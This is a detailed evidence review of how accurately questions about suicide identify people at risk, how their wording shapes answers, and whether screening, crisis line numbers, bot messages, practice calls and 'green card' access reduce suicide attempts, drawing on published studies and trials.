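People who recommend asking about suicide often don't distinguish between three claims: that asking is safe, that it finds people at risk, and that it prevents attempts. The evidence for safety is fairly good, though imprecise. Asking finds many people with suicidal thoughts, but it misses more than half of those who later die by suicide, and most people who say yes never make an attempt. No trial has shown that asking alone prevents attempts.

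### What a "no" is worth

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, including 5,811 who died by suicide. The pooled sensitivity was 41% (95% interval 35% to 48%), so about six in ten of those who died had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment. Among psychiatric patients, 46% of those who died had expressed them, compared with 22% in other settings, such as general practice and the military.

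The studies do not show that six in ten lied. In 52 of the 71 studies, clinicians judged ideation in their own way instead of using a structured method, and most of the papers do not make clear how. Some of these patients may never have been asked about suicidal thoughts. Others probably answered truthfully, because suicidal thoughts come and go over short periods and the studies often followed people for years after a single assessment.

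Many people who die by suicide do not tell health professionals about suicidal thoughts, even near the time of death. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (McCabe, Sterno and colleagues, 2017) cites a US study in which most patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal ideation at their last contact with services. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which only 28.7% of people had disclosed suicidal intent to a health professional before they died. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults*, a Swedish study, reports that medical records mentioned suicidal thoughts for 21% of the children and 31% of the young adults who died, although about nine in ten had been in contact with health care in the previous two years.

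People who have had suicidal thoughts can sincerely answer no when asked about them, because a word like "seriously" in the question leaves them to decide whether their thoughts count. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 of 1,570 participants said they had never "seriously thought about" killing themselves. Researchers then showed them a list of more specific thoughts. Eleven of the 332 said they had thought "I should kill myself" and another 35 had thought that maybe they should, so the opening question had missed active suicidal thoughts in 14% of them. A further 38% had had passive thoughts, such as wishing to be dead. The sample was unusual in that nearly four in five participants had said yes to the opening question, so these percentages won't carry over to the general public.

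### What a "yes" is worth

Most people who say yes do not die by suicide. In the 29 studies for which McHugh and colleagues could calculate the share, 1.7% of people who said yes died by suicide over an average of 9.1 years. This share, called the positive predictive value, was 3.9% among psychiatric patients and 0.3% in other settings.

The figure is so low mainly because suicide is rare. Suppose 100,000 people outside psychiatric care answer the question and 60 of them die by suicide over the next four years or so, which is close to the US rate. With the 22% sensitivity and 96% specificity that McHugh and colleagues found in such settings, 13 of the 60 would have expressed suicidal thoughts, along with about 4,000 people who did not die by suicide. The other 47 deaths would be among the roughly 96,000 people who had expressed none.

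Still, across all the studies, the odds of suicide were 3.4 times higher among people who had expressed ideation, and 8.5 times higher in the four studies that asked about suicide plans or threats. Results varied widely, however, and a new study could plausibly find almost no association or a very strong one. McHugh and colleagues conclude that clinicians should keep asking because they learn from the answer how distressed a patient is, but should not use it to predict suicide. That is also the better reason for Ana to ask Sam. She needs to know how he is tonight, and his answer is good evidence of that, though it is weak evidence of whether he will be alive in nine years.

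Screening questionnaires produce many false alarms even when they are used to detect suicidal thoughts rather than predict death by suicide. Suppose 4% of 1,000 patients have significant suicidal ideation, and all 1,000 answer the four-question ASQ, which had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6% in its original study.

| | ASQ positive | ASQ negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has suicidal ideation | 39 | 1 | 40 |
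| Does not | 119 | 841 | 960 |
| Total | 158 | 842 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 39 ÷ 158, or about 25%. In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same questions, 66% of people who screened positive would have suicidal ideation in a clinic where 20% of patients had it, and 7% would in a group where 1% had it. A negative result is much more reliable in this example, since only one of the 842 patients who screened negative has suicidal ideation.

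That reassurance is limited because the study checked the ASQ against another questionnaire, the SIQ, and not against later suicide. A patient who hides suicidal thoughts on both questionnaires counts as a correct negative. Some of the 119 "false" positives may also deserve attention, since one ASQ item covers any past suicide attempt, and someone who has made an attempt may not have suicidal thoughts now.

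The ASQ is less accurate at predicting later events. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* describes two earlier studies at one children's emergency department that tested whether the ASQ predicted a return visit for a suicide-related problem. Its sensitivity was 77% in the first study, which covered 15,003 patients, and 67% in the second, in which staff screened everyone. Specificity was about 85% in both.

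Routine screening may miss even more people at risk. In the first year of screening at the medical center described in *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*, only 6.7% of patients aged 12 to 24 and 2.4% of those aged 25 and over screened positive. If the ASQ's specificity had been 87.6% there, about 12% would have screened positive even if nobody had been suicidal. Either the questions produced far fewer false positives at this hospital, or many patients answered no to an admitting nurse when they would have answered yes to a researcher.

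The adults' answers make the second explanation plausible. One attempt decades ago is enough for a positive screen, so patients with a history but no current suicidal thoughts should easily outnumber those who are currently suicidal. Among the younger patients they did, by 1,089 to 282, but among the adults only 560 had a history without current thoughts, while 804 were currently suicidal. Nurses may have recorded a yes mostly for adults whose crisis was already obvious.

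### Screening compared with medical records

Besides asking patients about suicide, hospitals can calculate their risk from medical records. Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues (2025), in *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk*, compared the two methods in 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 at a children's emergency department in the northeastern US. Hospital staff treated 495 of them (2.5%) for a suicide attempt during a follow-up of six months to two and a half years.

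Staff first used the ASQ. If it was positive but the patient had no current suicidal thoughts, they added a short version of the Columbia scale to sort the patient into low, moderate or high risk. The algorithm used the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, past diagnoses and past attempts. Aseltine and colleagues trained it on 90% of the patients and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with a different tenth tested each time. They set its threshold so that it flagged the same share of patients as screening did.

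| | Screening | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Share of later attempters who were flagged | 37% | 51% |
| Share of flagged patients who later attempted | 11% | 16% |

Screening and the algorithm often identified different people. Of the 495 patients who went on to attempt suicide, both methods flagged 126, only screening flagged 55, and only the algorithm flagged 125. Together they found 306 (61.8%) and missed 189, but combining them also meant flagging more patients overall.

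The comparison is somewhat unfair to screening. Staff referred patients who were flagged by screening for further assessment and help, and if that help prevented an attempt, the results count the patient as a false alarm. Nobody acted on the algorithm's flags, so its results weren't affected in this way. Aseltine and colleagues also counted "low risk" patients as negative, although these patients had screened positive on the ASQ. A companion study of the same department, *Feasibility and importance of universal suicide screening in a pediatric emergency department*, found that among patients who came back within six months, those in the low-risk group were 7.1 times as likely to have made an attempt as those with a negative ASQ, and those in the high-risk group were 15.5 times as likely. Counting low-risk patients as positive would have caught more of the later attempters but raised more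 false alarms.

The algorithm's advantage depends on having a patient's medical history. The patients it flagged had a median of 11 recorded diagnoses, compared with 8 for those flagged by screening. It has little information about someone who has never sought care, and Ana has no such record for Sam. Screening depends on staff asking the questions. Staff screened 88% of patients in this department, but in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, a study of American Indian patients, staff completed the ASQ for only 62.7%.

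### How the wording changes the answer

Many clinicians ask about suicide in a way that makes it easier to say no. A yes-or-no question nearly always leans one way. "Are you feeling low?" invites a yes and "Not feeling low?" a no. Words such as "any", "ever" and "at all" also push towards no. *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*, a review, quotes the question "You don't feel suicidal do you?", which a patient who does feel suicidal can answer truthfully only by contradicting the doctor.

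McCabe, Sterno and colleagues watched video recordings of 319 outpatient psychiatric appointments in the UK. Psychiatrists asked about suicidal thoughts 83 times, and 62 of those questions (75%) invited the answer "no", as in "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?"

| How the patient answered | Question invited "no" (62) | Question invited "yes" (21) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 66% | 43% |
| Yes | 10% | 38% |
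| With an account of how they felt | 24% | 19% |

The opening question mattered because the psychiatrists seldom returned to it. They moved on to another topic after a no and did a detailed assessment only after a yes. About a quarter of patients described mixed or uncertain feelings instead, and the psychiatrists then tended to press them for a yes or a no. One patient, in tears, said she would sometimes like it all to stop. Her psychiatrist rephrased the question several times, each time in a way that invited a no, and changed the subject once she confirmed that she had never harmed herself.

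Nine in ten of these patients had schizophrenia, and fewer than half of those invited agreed to take part, so they were not a random sample of people in distress. The psychiatrists also chose their own wording, so they may have asked "You're not suicidal?" mainly when they had reason to think the patient wasn't. McCabe and colleagues checked this against the patients' symptom ratings and found that psychiatrists were not significantly more likely to use a yes-inviting question with patients who had more suicidal ideation. But there were so few questions that the researchers could easily have missed a real tendency.

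The emergency department recordings, which McCabe, Bergen and colleagues made in England in 2018 and 2019, avoid part of that problem because every patient had come to the hospital with suicidal thoughts or after harming themselves. Even so, patients disclosed thoughts or plans of self-harm in response to only 2 of 26 no-inviting questions (8%), compared with 12 of 20 yes-inviting questions (60%, though the paper reports 65%). When patients said no to a no-inviting question, about a third showed signs of withdrawing from the conversation, such as looking at the floor or answering in a flat voice.

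A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, but wording may not account for all of it. Clinicians asked about several things, including current thoughts, plans, and whether the patient would be all right overnight. Fewer people have a suicide plan than have suicidal thoughts, so if clinicians used "any" more often when they asked about plans, those questions would have drawn more noes however they were phrased. A randomized trial that both papers cite provides better evidence that a single word can matter. Doctors who asked patients whether they had "some" other concerns to discuss brought out more concerns than doctors who asked about "any". However, that trial was not about suicide, and it is much harder for patients to say yes to a question about suicide.

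Patients have strong reasons to conceal suicidal thoughts, however the question is worded. McCabe and colleagues list shame, stigma, and the fear of losing control over what happens next, including being admitted to a hospital or having their children taken away. In the emergency department, clinicians sometimes tied the question to going home, for instance by asking whether patients thought they could stay safe if they left. Someone who has waited for hours and wants to leave has an obvious reason to reassure the clinician. Other patients couldn't honestly give the assurance the clinician wanted. One replied that he would like to say no, but did not think he could guarantee it.

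Clinicians have their own reasons to prefer that a patient answer no. A yes means a longer assessment and perhaps a referral, and some clinicians doubt that this would help the patient. McCabe, Sterno and colleagues suggest that clinicians and patients may both avoid the subject because it is painful. They also cite research in which patients played down their suicidal thoughts more when a clinician asked than when they reported the thoughts on their own.

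By these standards Ana asked well. With "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" she named suicide, worded the question to favour a yes, and didn't ask him to promise anything about the future. In the emergency department, patients said more when asked open questions beginning with "what", "when" or "how", especially if they had mixed feelings, so one of those would be a good way to follow his yes.

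### Does screening prevent attempts?

In their review for the US Preventive Services Task Force, Viswanathan and colleagues found no trial in children or adolescents that compared screening with no screening and measured any health benefit. They found only one acceptable study of suicide screening's accuracy in this age group. It tested a 20-item questionnaire on about 580 young people at risk of dropping out of school, and the questionnaire's specificity was just 60%.

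The evidence on adults is hardly better. *Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?* (Smith, 2023) summarizes the companion review by O'Connor and colleagues. The review included only one trial of suicide screening, the London trial described earlier, which was far too small to show an effect on attempts. The task force had already judged the evidence insufficient in 2014. Even so, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, requires them to screen certain patients for suicide risk, mainly those with emotional or behavioral disorders.

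Screening can only prevent attempts if useful help follows, and trials of such help have had mixed results. In 12 trials of help for adults at risk, the odds of an attempt were 6% lower than in the comparison groups, with a 95% interval from 27% lower to 22% higher. That estimate is a very slight decrease, whereas Smith writes that screening followed by such help may increase attempts. The trial of online coping skills described earlier suggests that a particular program can do harm. Viswanathan and colleagues found that treatment reduced hopelessness among adolescents, but its effects on other suicide-related outcomes were inconsistent or not statistically significant. Nearly all of those trials compared the new treatment with usual care, which often included active treatment.

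The most informative study of adults is ED-SAFE, which tested screening alone before adding further help. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (Miller, Camargo and colleagues, 2017) reports on 1,376 patients recruited at eight US emergency departments, all of whom had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the week before their visit. Each department began with usual care, then screened every patient for suicide risk, and in the third phase added an intervention to the screening. The intervention included a second risk assessment by the physician, a safety plan for patients to fill in themselves, and up to seven phone calls from advisors over the following year. The advisors could also call a relative or partner.

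| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year | Attempts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% | 0.45 |
| Universal screening | 377 | 21.5% | 0.44 |
| Screening plus intervention | 502 | 18.3% | 0.31 |

Screening alone made almost no difference to the rate of suicide attempts. With the intervention, the rate was 28% lower than under usual care, though the confidence interval ranged from 48% lower to no difference. By the paper's estimate, the program would have to reach 22 patients to prevent one of them from attempting suicide that year. Five attempts were fatal, two in the usual-care phase and three in the intervention phase, which is too few to compare.

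ED-SAFE can't establish that the benefit came entirely from help and not at all from asking. Clinicians had already identified all 1,376 patients as suicidal, so the study left out the people whom universal screening is meant to find. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that screening did detect more patients at risk. For ethical reasons, the researchers also phoned participants in every phase to assess their risk, and connected them to a hotline if they seemed in danger. Patients in the usual-care phase therefore got more questions and more support than usual care provides.

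The direct comparison between the last two phases is imprecise as well. The share of patients who attempted suicide was 3.2 percentage points lower with the intervention than with screening alone. By the formula used earlier for the school trial, the 95% interval runs from about 8.5 points lower to 2 points higher. The phases also ran one after another, without randomization, so something else that changed between 2010 and 2013 could have contributed to the difference. Miller and colleagues found much the same result after adjusting for the season and for differences between the groups, and national suicide rates did not fall over the period.

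If the intervention worked, most of its effect probably came from the phone contact. Only 17 of the 502 patients had a record of the standard second assessment, and 37% of those who took the first call said they had received a written safety plan. By contrast, 61% of all patients completed at least one call, and the advisors left messages or sent letters to those they could not reach.

ED-SAFE 2 then tested whether ordinary hospital staff could deliver this kind of care. Eight emergency departments started improving their procedures at staggered, randomly assigned times. A central aim was better safety planning, in which staff and patient write the plan together. The program reduced suicide risk, according to NIMH's *Emergency Department Intervention Reduces Adult Suicide Risk*. But the researchers sampled only patients who had already screened positive, so this too is evidence about what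 to do once risk has been identified.

An effect of screening itself would be very hard to detect. If screening finds 37% of the patients who would otherwise attempt suicide, as in the children's emergency department, and the help that follows prevents a fifth of their attempts, roughly as in ED-SAFE, attempts among all patients would fall by about 7%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that none of these patients would have received help without screening. If 2.5% of patients make an attempt, a trial would need more than 100,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. The lack of such a trial does not mean that screening is useless, but any benefit depends on the help that follows, and improving that help would probably prevent more attempts than adding another questionnaire.

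### When the response is automatic

Responding to a person's answer can also do harm, and an automatic response may be riskier because nobody sees how the person takes it. The DISCOVER trial tested automated feedback after an online depression questionnaire in Germany. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the trial's data to look for negative effects.

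The participants were adults who scored at least 10 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire whose ninth item asks about thoughts of death or self-injury. None had a diagnosis of depression or treatment for it in the previous year. After they answered, a computer randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group received no feedback. Another saw a standard message saying they had significant symptoms of depression, advising them to see a professional, and giving general information and links. The third saw similar content tailored to their symptoms and concerns.

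| Suicidal thoughts more frequent than at the start | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 6.4% | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| After 6 months | 9.4% | 10.5% | 13.1% |

After one month, people who received the standard message were almost twice as likely as those who received no feedback to be having suicidal thoughts more often than before (relative risk 1.92, 95% interval 1.14 to 3.24, P = .01). No other difference in the table was statistically significant. Everyone answered the same questions, so the trial is not evidence that asking about suicide did harm.

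Chance may well explain the result. Sikorski and colleagues made 16 comparisons between the feedback groups and the group without feedback, and did not correct for multiple comparisons because they were more worried about missing a harm than about raising a false alarm. If the feedback had no effect and the 16 tests were independent, the probability of at least one P value below .05 would be 56%. The pattern over time also doesn't suggest a steady effect, since the tailored group had the highest rate by six months. Sikorski and colleagues could not explain why a standard message would do harm when a very similar tailored one did not.

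Their main analysis also left out people who had not opened or properly read the feedback. Nobody in the group that received no feedback could be excluded for the same reason, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. An analysis of everyone randomized gave similar results, but when the researchers assumed that everybody who dropped out had got worse, the relative risk fell to 1.26 and was no longer statistically significant.

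Sikorski and colleagues cannot rule out that standard feedback increases suicidal thoughts. Even a small risk would be hard to justify, because in the original trial neither kind of feedback led more people to start treatment or made them less depressed.

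## Do people who are given a crisis line's number use it, and does having it help?

Most people who get a crisis line's number do not use it soon afterwards, even if they have severe suicidal thoughts. Short messages and practice calls might get some of them to use it, but the evidence for both is mixed. There is little evidence that having a number reduces self-harm, partly because so few people in the trials used it.

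### From the number to the call

After Ana tells Sam about 988, he still has to remember the number, decide that his trouble is worth a call, dial or text, and wait for an answer. If the counselor refers him to a clinic, he then has to go. Researchers have measured how many people take some of these steps, each in a different group:

| Step | Group | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the page about contacting a helpline | People who had just taken its online self-test for suicidal thoughts | Under 10% |
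| Said they were "very likely" to use a listed crisis service | App users whose posts suggested a crisis | 22% |
| Said some hours later that they had tried one | Users of the same app who saw only the list | 40% of those who replied |
| Phoned at least once in six months | Hospital patients given an emergency number after self-harm | 17% |
| Made or kept an appointment within two to four weeks | Suicidal callers whom a crisis line referred to mental health care | 35% |

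These shares can't be multiplied together because the groups and time periods are too different. 113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline, offers the self-test. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people complete it each month and 70% of them score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts. Some may call later without opening the contact page, but the helpline can't track this because its services are anonymous. The appointment figure from *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) means that many callers drop out even after a successful call.

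Use is low in the wider population too. *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement with the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues, 2026) cites data showing that only about 5% of people in distress have used a crisis line. That figure includes people who never had a number to call. But in a small survey of veterans in psychiatric hospital care after a suicidal crisis, described in the VA Office of Research and Development's *Crisis Line Facilitation (CLF)*, fewer than half had ever used the veterans' line, and fewer than a third had used it in the past year.

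### Reasons for not calling

In a trial on the Dutch helpline's website, 772 people with severe suicidal thoughts said why they might not want to talk to a counselor. The most common reason, chosen by 27%, was that their problems weren't serious enough. 21% doubted that the helpline could help, 19% were scared to talk about their feelings, 12% would rather solve the problem themselves, and 11% were scared that people would find out. The participants' average score on the self-test was about 33 out of 50, and the threshold for severe thoughts is 21. Many people therefore underestimate how serious their situation is.

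Users of Koko, an app for peer support, gave different reasons. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* Platform, asked users who seemed to be in crisis what might keep them from using crisis services. They could choose more than one reason:

| Reason | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53% |
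| "Don't want police called" | 43% |
| "Thoughts too intense" | 31% |
| "Don't trust professionals" | 20% |
| "Don't have a phone" | 14% |

The two lists differ partly because the researchers offered different options. The Dutch list had no item about the police. Koko's had no item for people who thought they weren't in danger and could cope alone, although this was among the most common reasons when users answered in their own words. Jaroszewski and colleagues left that item out because a bot can't determine whether such a user is mistaken, and disagreeing might sound dismissive.

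Fear of losing control also appears in other research. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite a study in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines mentioned fear of hospitalization as a barrier. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because a call might lead to an involuntary psychiatric hold. One veteran interviewed for *We don't talk about these things* felt comfortable with the person who answered but disliked that police then came to his house.

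People with psychosis face further obstacles. Bornheimer and colleagues interviewed three patients with schizoaffective disorder and seven staff at a community mental health service in the US Midwest. The patients said they did not think of seeking help when they had symptoms. Staff said some patients remembered being restrained in a hospital, and some had no reliable access to a phone. One staff member said signs advertise 988 without explaining what happens when someone calls.

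Some psychologists think that suicidal thoughts themselves make people refuse help, a tendency they call help negation. Distress may narrow a person's thinking until avoiding everyone seems the best option. If they are right, the people at highest risk should be the least willing to call. The Koko trial gives this idea little support, since high-risk users were about as likely as others to say they would use the services. High-risk users were slightly less likely to answer the follow-up questions, but the difference could be due to chance.

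A brief explanation can correct a mistaken belief about what a helpline does. It is less useful to someone who prefers chatting to phoning, though a text service may suit them. Among Koko users who saw only the list, 14.4% of those who replied had used a crisis text line and 4.6% had used a suicide hotline. When Ana tells Sam that he can call or text 988, mentioning texting may matter more than it seems.

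### What Koko's extra messages did

Koko's users post short descriptions of stressful situations, and other users help them see those situations differently. Most users are young, with an average age of about 18 in a separate survey. In August and September 2017, 39,450 people signed up, and the company randomly assigned each to one of two versions of the app.

Software classified every post as a crisis or not. A crisis meant a possible risk of serious, imminent physical harm, whether from the user's own actions or from abuse by someone else. Three trained moderators reviewed any post that the software classified with less than 95% confidence. In a test on more than 10,000 posts, this system caught 64% of crises, and 90% of the posts it flagged were crises. During the trial it flagged 1,580 users, 5.4% of those who posted.

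A bot then messaged each of them and asked what was troubling them most. If users mentioned suicide, self-injury or another serious concern, the bot asked about suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts. As soon as an answer indicated high risk, it stopped asking and showed a list of crisis services. Everyone else the system had flagged also saw the list, which Koko matched to the user's country and problem.

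The comparison group received only the list. The bot also asked the other group how likely they were to try the services, and anyone who was not "very likely" could tap a reason for their hesitation and read two or three sentences about it. Users who feared a police visit, for example, read that emergency dispatches happen in less than 1% of cases. According to the 988 dispatch figures given earlier, that is about right for dispatches against a person's will but too low for all dispatches.

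Five hours after showing the list, Koko invited users to answer follow-up questions, including whether they had tried any of the services.

| | List only | List plus questions and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Of those who answered, had tried a service | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Of all flagged users, if nobody else had tried one | 16% | 21% |

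Among users who answered, those who got the extra messages were 23% more likely to report trying a service (relative risk 1.23, 95% interval 1.03 to 1.46). The difference is 9 percentage points, with an interval of about 1.5 to 17 points by the formula used earlier for the school trial. If the estimate is right, one more person tries a service for every 11 who get the messages.

This result is uncertain, however, because 59% of the flagged users never replied. The two groups replied at almost the same rate, and estimating the missing answers statistically made little difference. But that method assumes that people who didn't reply behaved like those with similar records who did. If, among the users who never replied, 20% of those who got the extra messages tried a service, compared with 27% of those without them, the two groups' overall rates would be equal. The data give no reason to expect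 such a gap, but they don't rule it out.

Another weakness of the self-reports is that the group the bot had pressed to consider using the services may have felt more pressure to say they had. Oddly, among the 281 users who said that Koko had misclassified them and that they weren't in crisis, 41% of those who answered the follow-up reported using a crisis service, about the same rate as everyone else. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some had denied a real crisis, but some may have counted opening a link as trying a service.

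If the extra messages worked, it is unclear which part helped. Users who read about more of the reasons were no more likely to report using a service, so the question about their intentions may have mattered more than the explanations. Stated intentions only roughly predicted what people did. Of those who said "very likely", 69% later reported using a service, compared with 43% of the others. Morris co-founded Koko, which is another reason to want an independent test.

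### The Dutch trial

A late 2022 trial by Van der Burgt and colleagues used a more objective outcome. The researchers randomized 1,222 people who had taken the Dutch self-test, had severe suicidal thoughts, and did not expect to contact the helpline. They asked all participants why not. One group then read advice tailored to their reason, with quotations from counselors and from someone who had sought help. The comparison group read the helpline's usual general advice. At the end, participants chose between a button to exit and a button to contact the helpline.

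The tailored advice did not lead more people to the helpline. Of those who finished, 33.1% chose the helpline button after the tailored advice and 35.7% after the general advice (odds ratio 0.87, 95% interval 0.64 to 1.18). The interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points lower with the tailored advice to 4 higher. A gain as large as Koko's is therefore unlikely here, but a gain of two to four points would be compatible with both trials.

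Participants who read the tailored advice said they were more likely to contact the helpline in the future, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, but the advice didn't change whether they pressed the button a moment later. This makes Koko's self-reports look less reliable.

More participants also abandoned the tailored version before the end (40%, compared with 34%). This difference is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and may simply be because the tailored text was longer. If everyone who left early counts as not choosing the helpline, 20% chose it with tailored advice and 24% with general advice.

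Still, the trials don't directly contradict each other. In the Dutch trial, the comparison group also had to name a reason and then read encouraging advice, while Koko's comparison group saw only a list. If being asked about their reasons helps people, both Dutch groups would have benefited, and comparing them would not show that effect.

Fewer than 10% of test-takers normally open the contact page. Both groups also used the button at a far higher rate than that, even though the trial had excluded the people most willing to call. A direct choice between two buttons may increase use more than any wording does. But the participants had volunteered for a study, the trial didn't randomize the buttons, and pressing one isn't the same as talking to a counselor.

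### Automatic panels on social media

Many social media platforms automatically show crisis hotlines when someone searches for or posts a word such as "suicide". Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) write in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research has examined whether young people use these hotlines.

Koko's comparison group comes closest to a test of an ordinary panel, because its members saw an automatic list with no persuasion afterwards. If their self-reports are accurate, between 16% and 40% tried a service, depending on how many of those who didn't report back did so. The share would probably be lower for an ordinary panel, because Koko's users had just posted about a personal crisis and many had answered a bot's questions about it. Someone who searches for "suicide" may be a student, or a worried friend like Ana, with no reason to call. A low click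 rate is therefore only weak evidence that a panel doesn't help the people who need it, and a high number of views doesn't show that it does.

### Practicing the call

People who have never called a crisis line don't know what to expect, and a practice call could remove some of the fear. Ilgen, Stewart and colleagues describe a session built around this idea in *Developing and Testing Crisis Line Facilitation* (2021). A therapist talks with a patient about an earlier suicidal crisis, what the line does, and what would make it easier or harder to call. The patient then phones the line with the therapist in the room, and they discuss how it went. The session takes about an hour.

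The US Department of Veterans Affairs tested the session with just over 300 patients at two hospitals in Michigan. All were in psychiatric care after a suicidal crisis, and none had used the Veterans Crisis Line in the past year. The comparison group got the same printed information, a short explanation of the line, and encouragement to use it. Researchers interviewed the patients over the next 12 months, mainly to count their contacts with the line but also to track suicide attempts and visits to mental health clinics.

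Bornheimer and colleagues, who include Ilgen, summarize research on the session. They write that participants found it helpful, felt more comfortable and confident about calling in a crisis, and reported fewer suicide attempts afterwards. Bornheimer and colleagues do not mention whether participants called more often, which is the outcome the veterans' trial was designed to change. They also give no figures and do not make clear whether participants reported fewer attempts than a comparison group.

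The trial was also meant to test whether the line itself works. Researchers can't randomly deny veterans a service that is open to all of them, but they can randomly encourage some to use it. If the encouraged group calls more and makes fewer suicide attempts, the calls may be the reason. This holds only if the encouragement doesn't affect attempts in any other way, which is doubtful here. An hour with a therapist, reviewing a past crisis and planning for the next one, could prevent attempts even if the patient never phoned the line again.

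The Department of Veterans Affairs ran its trial in a hospital, where therapists have time and patients are available. Veeva's *Facilitating Use of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in Alcohol Patients* describes a second trial of the session, which had 488 patients and gave the comparison group a brochure. Bornheimer and colleagues want to adapt the session for people with psychosis, but the staff they interviewed worried about turnover and the time training would take.

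### Staying until someone answers

In a warm handoff, the referrer connects the person directly to the next helper instead of only giving them a number. Ana comes close to this when she offers to sit with Sam while he calls. A warm handoff should avoid several of the losses described above, because Sam doesn't have to remember the number or find the courage to dial alone.

The practice call resembles a warm handoff, but takes place before the next crisis. None of the trials described so far compared a warm handoff with a plain referral during a crisis. The nearest pooled evidence comes from *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), which combined six trials that measured whether brief help after an attempt gets people into mental health care. The odds of reaching care were 2.25 times as high with brief help as in the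 comparison groups, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 7.17, which is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit, or some harm. Homan and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence very low.

A direct comparison would be far easier than a trial that counts deaths. If 40% of people use a service after a plain referral and 50% do after a warm handoff, researchers would need about 385 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Crisis services can also randomize on a large scale without withholding help. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* describes an August 2023 trial that assigned callers to the existing recorded greeting or one about 10 seconds shorter, based on the last four digits of their phone numbers. The analysis included 393,789 calls.

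### The green card trials

The best evidence on whether a phone number reduces self-harm comes from trials in British hospitals, which gave patients a "green card" offering emergency access to a psychiatrist. The first trial, reported in *Secondary Prevention of Non-Fatal Deliberate Self-Harm* (Morgan and Jones, 1993), offered patients who had harmed themselves for the first time quick access to on-call trainee psychiatrists. A year later, these patients had significantly fewer episodes of self-harm than the comparison group and made considerably less use of medical and psychiatric services. The episodes included serious threats of self-harm as well as acts, so it is unclear how much actual self-harm fell.

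A larger trial did not confirm the benefit. Evans, Morgan and colleagues (1999), in *Crisis telephone consultation for deliberate self-harm patients*, randomized 827 patients admitted to a hospital after self-harm, including many who had harmed themselves before. On top of usual care, 417 of them got a card that let them phone an on-call psychiatrist at any hour for six months. After those six months, the odds of repeat self-harm were 20% higher in the card group, with a 95% interval from 18% lower to 75% higher. The results after a year were similar:

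| Harmed themselves again within a year | Card | No card | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 21.6% | 18.8% | 1.19 (0.85 to 1.67) |
| First-time patients | 13.6% | 15% | 0.89 (0.52 to 1.52) |
| Patients with earlier self-harm | 30.9% | 22.5% | 1.54 (0.98 to 2.42) |

The card seems to have helped first-time patients slightly and harmed those who had self-harmed before, but the evidence that its effect differed between the two groups is weak. In a direct comparison, the odds ratio for patients with earlier self-harm was 1.7 times the one for first-time patients (rough 95% interval 0.9 to 3.5), a difference that chance could explain (P = .12).

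There was good reason to look at first-time patients separately, because the 1993 trial had enrolled only them, and this makes the result more credible than one found by searching through many subgroups. But the apparent benefit faded with time. The odds ratio for first-time patients was 0.64 at six months and 0.89 at a year, when 30 of those with a card and 31 of those without had harmed themselves again. Evans and colleagues called conclusions about the subgroups "speculative". For patients with earlier self-harm, the trial makes a worthwhile benefit unlikely, because the confidence interval barely reaches below 1, but it does not establish that the card hurt them.

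Only 70 of the 417 patients phoned, most of them once and one 16 times. Those who phoned were much more likely to harm themselves again. The published odds ratio of 4.91 implies that about 34 of the 70 did so (49%), compared with 56 of the other 347 (16%). The more likely explanation is that people phoned when they were already in a bad state, though a disappointing call could have left some feeling rejected.

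With so few callers, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Suppose 35 of the 70 callers would otherwise have harmed themselves again, and the call prevented this for seven of them. That would lower the repeat rate in the card group by 1.7 percentage points. The interval for the whole trial runs from about 3 percentage points fewer repeats to 8 points more, so it does not rule out a benefit of that size. The trial shows that handing out cards made no large difference, but it did not test whether a good conversation helps the person who calls.

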